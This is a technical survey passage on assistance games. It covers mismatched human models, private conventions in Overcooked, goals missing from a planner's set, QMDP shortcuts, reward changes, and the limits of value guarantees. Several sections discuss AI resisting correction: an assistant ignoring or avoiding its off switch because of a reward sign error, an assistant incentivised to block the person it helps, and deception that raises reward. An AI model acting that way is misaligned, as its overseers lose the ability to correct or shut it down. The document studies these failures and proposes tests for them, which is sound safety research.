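| Robot expects teaching | 1.25 | 2 |

They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of tiles in three colours, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Everyone earned points for their own moves, but one group, the teachers, knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. A robot that expected no teaching inferred the safe colours more accurately than one that expected teaching. This was true for both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant for the teachers. Only 70% of the teachers fitted the teaching model better than the model of someone acting alone. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%. That drop is too small to explain the result,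 so real teaching must also differ from the model in other ways.

A human model that predicts actions better doesn't always fix this. In one of their examples, with two goals and nine observed actions, one model gives the actions four times as much probability as the other, but gives the true goals a lower probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148. The example depends on the assistant treating the goals as equally likely when one is twice as common, an error that the second model happens to offset. Still, assistants often start with wrong priors, so developers should test the inferred goals as well as the predicted actions.

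Malik and colleagues tested mismatched partners in their kitchen game with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained robots with four human models and paired each robot with all four kinds of simulated person:

| Simulated person | Right meal, average of all robots | Robot trained for error-free teaching | Robot trained for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 94% | 100% | 100% |
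| Teaches, some errors | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Acts alone, no errors | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| Acts alone, some errors | 41% | 36% | 48% |

Most of the loss in these results came from the person not teaching, whatever the robot expected. The wrong expectation made a clear difference in two cases. The robot trained for people who act alone and make errors got only 75% of meals right with teachers, while the other robots got at least 96%. With people who did act alone and make errors, that robot got 48% right and the others got between 36% and 41%. In the third row, the robot trained for error-free teaching did slightly better than the one trained for the type of person in that row. An exact best response should do at least as well as any other robot, so the gap is probably due to chance or approximate planning.

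In a 2026 reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control even if its model of them is wrong. The block game supports this. The robot that expects teaching always puts its own block at the side, so the person's block determines the shape. Someone who wants B but gets A can put their block on top next time. With the other robot, someone who wants A can do nothing to get it. Both the theorem and the reply can be right, because the theorem is about average payoffs and the reply is about which goals a person can reach.

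Both human models assume that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines people who are still finding out which options they like. Assistance that ignored this learning was worse than no assistance in almost every case. Modelling the learning usually helped, even when the assistant assumed the wrong learning rule. Every test with simulated people should therefore include some who are still learning what they like, and compare the results with those obtained without an assistant.

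### Conventions that people don't share

Policies trained together as a team suit each other, but a real person has had no part in that training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. Both know the goal, so the only difficulty is working together.

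Agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of other agents, did very well with their training partners but much worse with a model of a human player. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with a separate human model that imitated recorded players. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher than the others in three kitchen layouts and about the same as the best of them in two.

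Another planner tested in the study was close to the ideal of an assistant as half of an optimal joint policy. It computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carried out the first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. Its score fell sharply when its partner was the human model, largely because it kept planning as if this much slower partner would move optimally. Giving the planner the exact human model to plan with fixed this, but a planner with a slightly wrong model got stuck in loops.

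The agents' faults were easy to see. In one kitchen, people used both pots but the agents used only the top one, so an agent would wait for someone to collect soup from the top pot while that person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably inflated the agents' scores.

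This problem is easy to miss in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, an agent that expects 8 points gets 1 when its partner errs.

A developer can detect private conventions without human participants by training the team twice with different random seeds, then pairing the assistant from one run with the simulated human from the other. A large drop in the score means each team has its own conventions.

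The usual fix is to train with varied partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with deliberately different conventions scored higher in the ring-shaped kitchen than people paired with an expert human did on average. But partners also need different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. Partners trained only to maximize the game's reward all made onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoiled a person's plans to make tomato soup.

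Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found only partial support for Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that training on many layouts might force agents to learn more general habits. In a game where two agents have to meet at one of two places, agents trained with copies of themselves on many layouts handled new layouts well but still developed private conventions. With a new partner in a new layout, they scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners on varied layouts.

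That agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people playing Overcooked, it scored higher than five other methods, even though four of them had trained on the test kitchens and it hadn't. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. But both players knew the goal, so the results don't show how well the method would work for an assistant that has to infer the goal.

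### Goals the planner never considered

A planner can infer a goal only if the goal is in its set Θ. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals in the set, so an assistant can become confident in a bad explanation because the others are worse. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants meat and tomatoes without bread, but the robot's set contains only the sandwich and the soup. If its human model gives tomatoes a probability of 0.5 when the person wants soup and 0.01 when they want a sandwich, a single batch of tomatoes raises the probability of soup from 50% to 98%, and the robot adds bread that the person doesn't want.

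*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) examines this problem in robots that people correct by hand. In one example, a person pushes a robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but none of its possible goals includes that distance. Tracking uncertainty about the goals doesn't help, because the robot never considers that all of them might be wrong. A correction that would be an inefficient way to achieve any of the known goals suggests that the right one is missing.

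A robot can measure how well the features it knows about explain a person's correction. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot compares a person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on those features. If the person used much more effort than that, they probably wanted something the features don't capture, so the robot changes its estimate of the goal less. For example, a robot that knows only about its distance from the table can explain a push towards the table, but not one meant to keep a coffee mug upright. This stops the robot from learning the wrong goal, but it still has to ask what the person wanted.

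An error in the reward function can also make an assistant ignore its off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ, and no instruction can change its choice. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of games, and the team then loses 50 points. It can earn at most 2 in each of the other games, so its average score is negative whatever the person does.

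Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. If programmers hard-code obedience, the person can ask for the safe action and switch the AI off if it does anything else, which averages 0.9. But a faulty AI may then avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the AI for being switched off. A large reward makes even a correct AI switch itself off, and one equal to the reward it would otherwise have expected fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

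A developer can test for these faults by removing the true goal from the set or reversing the sign of one part of the reward, then checking whether the assistant still stops when someone tells it to.

### Expecting the uncertainty to vanish

One popular shortcut for POMDPs, called QMDP, assumes that the agent will know the full state after its next action. In an assistance game, this means the assistant expects to know the goal by then, so it ignores the need to find out.

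Suppose a robot has to move the table to either the window or the door, and each is equally likely to be right. The right place earns 10, the wrong one loses 10, asking a question loses 1, and waiting loses nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner calculates that waiting is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 8.5, so it waits. It repeats this calculation at every step, so it never asks and earns nothing, although asking at the start would have earned 8.5. Two signs of such a planner are that it earns far less than it predicts and that it asks hardly any questions.

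Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this shortcut in their method. It is exact in action-separable games, because the person's first action reveals the goal, but they note that it is rarely accurate for POMDPs in general.

In other tasks, the assistant learns the true reward only after a delay. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies these tasks. The best plan balances the expected reward against the ability to pursue other goals later. A planner that always expects to learn the goal at the next step waits too often. Suppose the assistant can earn a guaranteed 5 points now, or wait 20 steps to learn the goal and then earn 10. If rewards are discounted by 5% per step, waiting is worth only about 3.6 points, but the planner values it at 9.5 and waits.

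The fix is to plan at least a few steps ahead using the beliefs the assistant would actually have. Fern and colleagues found that little look-ahead is needed when people's ordinary actions quickly reveal their goals, so the extra computation matters most when those actions don't.

### Changing the reward

When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded their Minecraft assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, they made the training signal less noisy but also changed the assistant's goal. Suppose ten blocks are missing, and the person and the assistant would each place five. The shared reward is 10 whoever places them. Under the altered reward, the assistant gets 5 if they each place five, and up to 10 if it keeps the person from building. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this incentive could be dangerous.

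They did not report any blocking, but this assistant built so little that it may have been too weak to discover that strategy. To test a stronger assistant, a developer could check whether people's own actions fail more often when it is present, and whether its share of the work rises while the total completed falls.

A safer way to reduce noise is to keep the shared reward but, when scoring each choice, subtract an estimate of what the team would have earned if the assistant had waited. The estimate is the same for every choice, so subtracting it doesn't affect which choice is best.

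### What a value guarantee promises

Even if a developer avoids all these faults and the planner is merely inexact, the developer may learn little about the assistant's behaviour from a guarantee that the plan's value is close to optimal. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and every reachable belief within 0.01 of one that the planner considers, the error bound for the point-based planner of Malik and colleagues is 4, while the highest possible value is 20. An assistant that worked perfectly for 32 steps and did nothing useful after that would lose only 3.9 points, so the bound allows it.

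Even a much tighter guarantee allows similar problems. A policy that ignores every correction in 1% of episodes can still be within 1% of the optimum, even if it earns nothing in those episodes. In a million episodes, that is 10,000 failures. If corrections affect less than 1% of the reward, the policy can ignore every correction in every episode and still meet the guarantee.

A value guarantee limits a behaviour only if that behaviour always loses a lot of value. If a policy is within e points of optimal and each episode with an ignored correction falls at least d points short, such episodes occur with probability at most e/d. When e is 4, even a loss of all 20 points would limit them only to 20% of episodes. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because it also widens the range of rewards, and the error bound grows with that range.

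Nayebi uses this kind of argument to bound the probability of a safety violation by his assistant with five weighted scores. From the weights, he calculates three safety margins, for waiting for approval, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The combined error is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned total score. He divides this error by each margin, and the probability of a violation in a single round is at most the sum of the three results. If every margin is 10 points and the combined error is 0.1, the probability is at most 3%.

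This requires the learned score to be accurate for every possible history, including rare ones. The bound also weakens quickly over time. A violation in a late round hardly affects the discounted total, so late violations can be likely even when the loss of value is small. With a discount factor of 0.1, which is close to the highest that Nayebi's other conditions allow, ten rounds multiply the bound by about 1.1 billion.

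### Which safety claims survive

The best-known safety claim about assistance games is that an assistant unsure of the goal has a reason to defer to people and let them correct it. If its model is right and only its calculations are inexact, it will still defer when deferring is sufficiently better than the alternatives. For example, if its estimate of each option's value can be off by up to 4 points, it is certain to defer only when deferring is worth over 8 points more than any alternative.

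The claim can fail completely if the model is wrong. Carey points out that the theorems behind it assume the assistant has the correct beliefs about θ, and calls them "no substitute for a working shutdown button". A hard-coded switch depends on less. It requires only that one small part of the system works and that the assistant can't avoid the switch.

When an assistant has no private information, the result guarantees only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interfering with what people see. If a planner finds a different optimal pair, or a nearly optimal one, the assistant may still interfere.

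*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether an assistant should treat a shutdown order as evidence about the reward instead of simply obeying it. Defenders point out that people sometimes give bad orders, and an assistant that always obeys can't improve on them. Critics answer that people most need to be able to shut the assistant down when its model is wrong. Making the assistant less certain of the reward only partly answers this objection, because too much uncertainty makes it perform worse, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes.

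Laidlaw and colleagues defend assistance games with an argument about incentives that holds even if the assistant isn't optimal. During training, the reward comes from the person's real goal and not from their approval, so fooling them brings no reward by itself. That is an advantage over training on people's ratings, as long as the training reward is correct. But the argument doesn't rule out deception that increases the real reward, as when an assistant disguises a computer to learn what someone prefers.

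The assistant also responded sensibly when people corrected it, although nobody had proved that it would. That is better evidence about this assistant than a theorem about an optimal one, but it comes from a study with only 16 people. If an assistant ignored corrections in 1% of sessions, there would be an 85% chance of not seeing the fault in 16 sessions, and a developer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Simulated people make it easy to run that many sessions, but they can reveal only the faults that their behaviour provokes.
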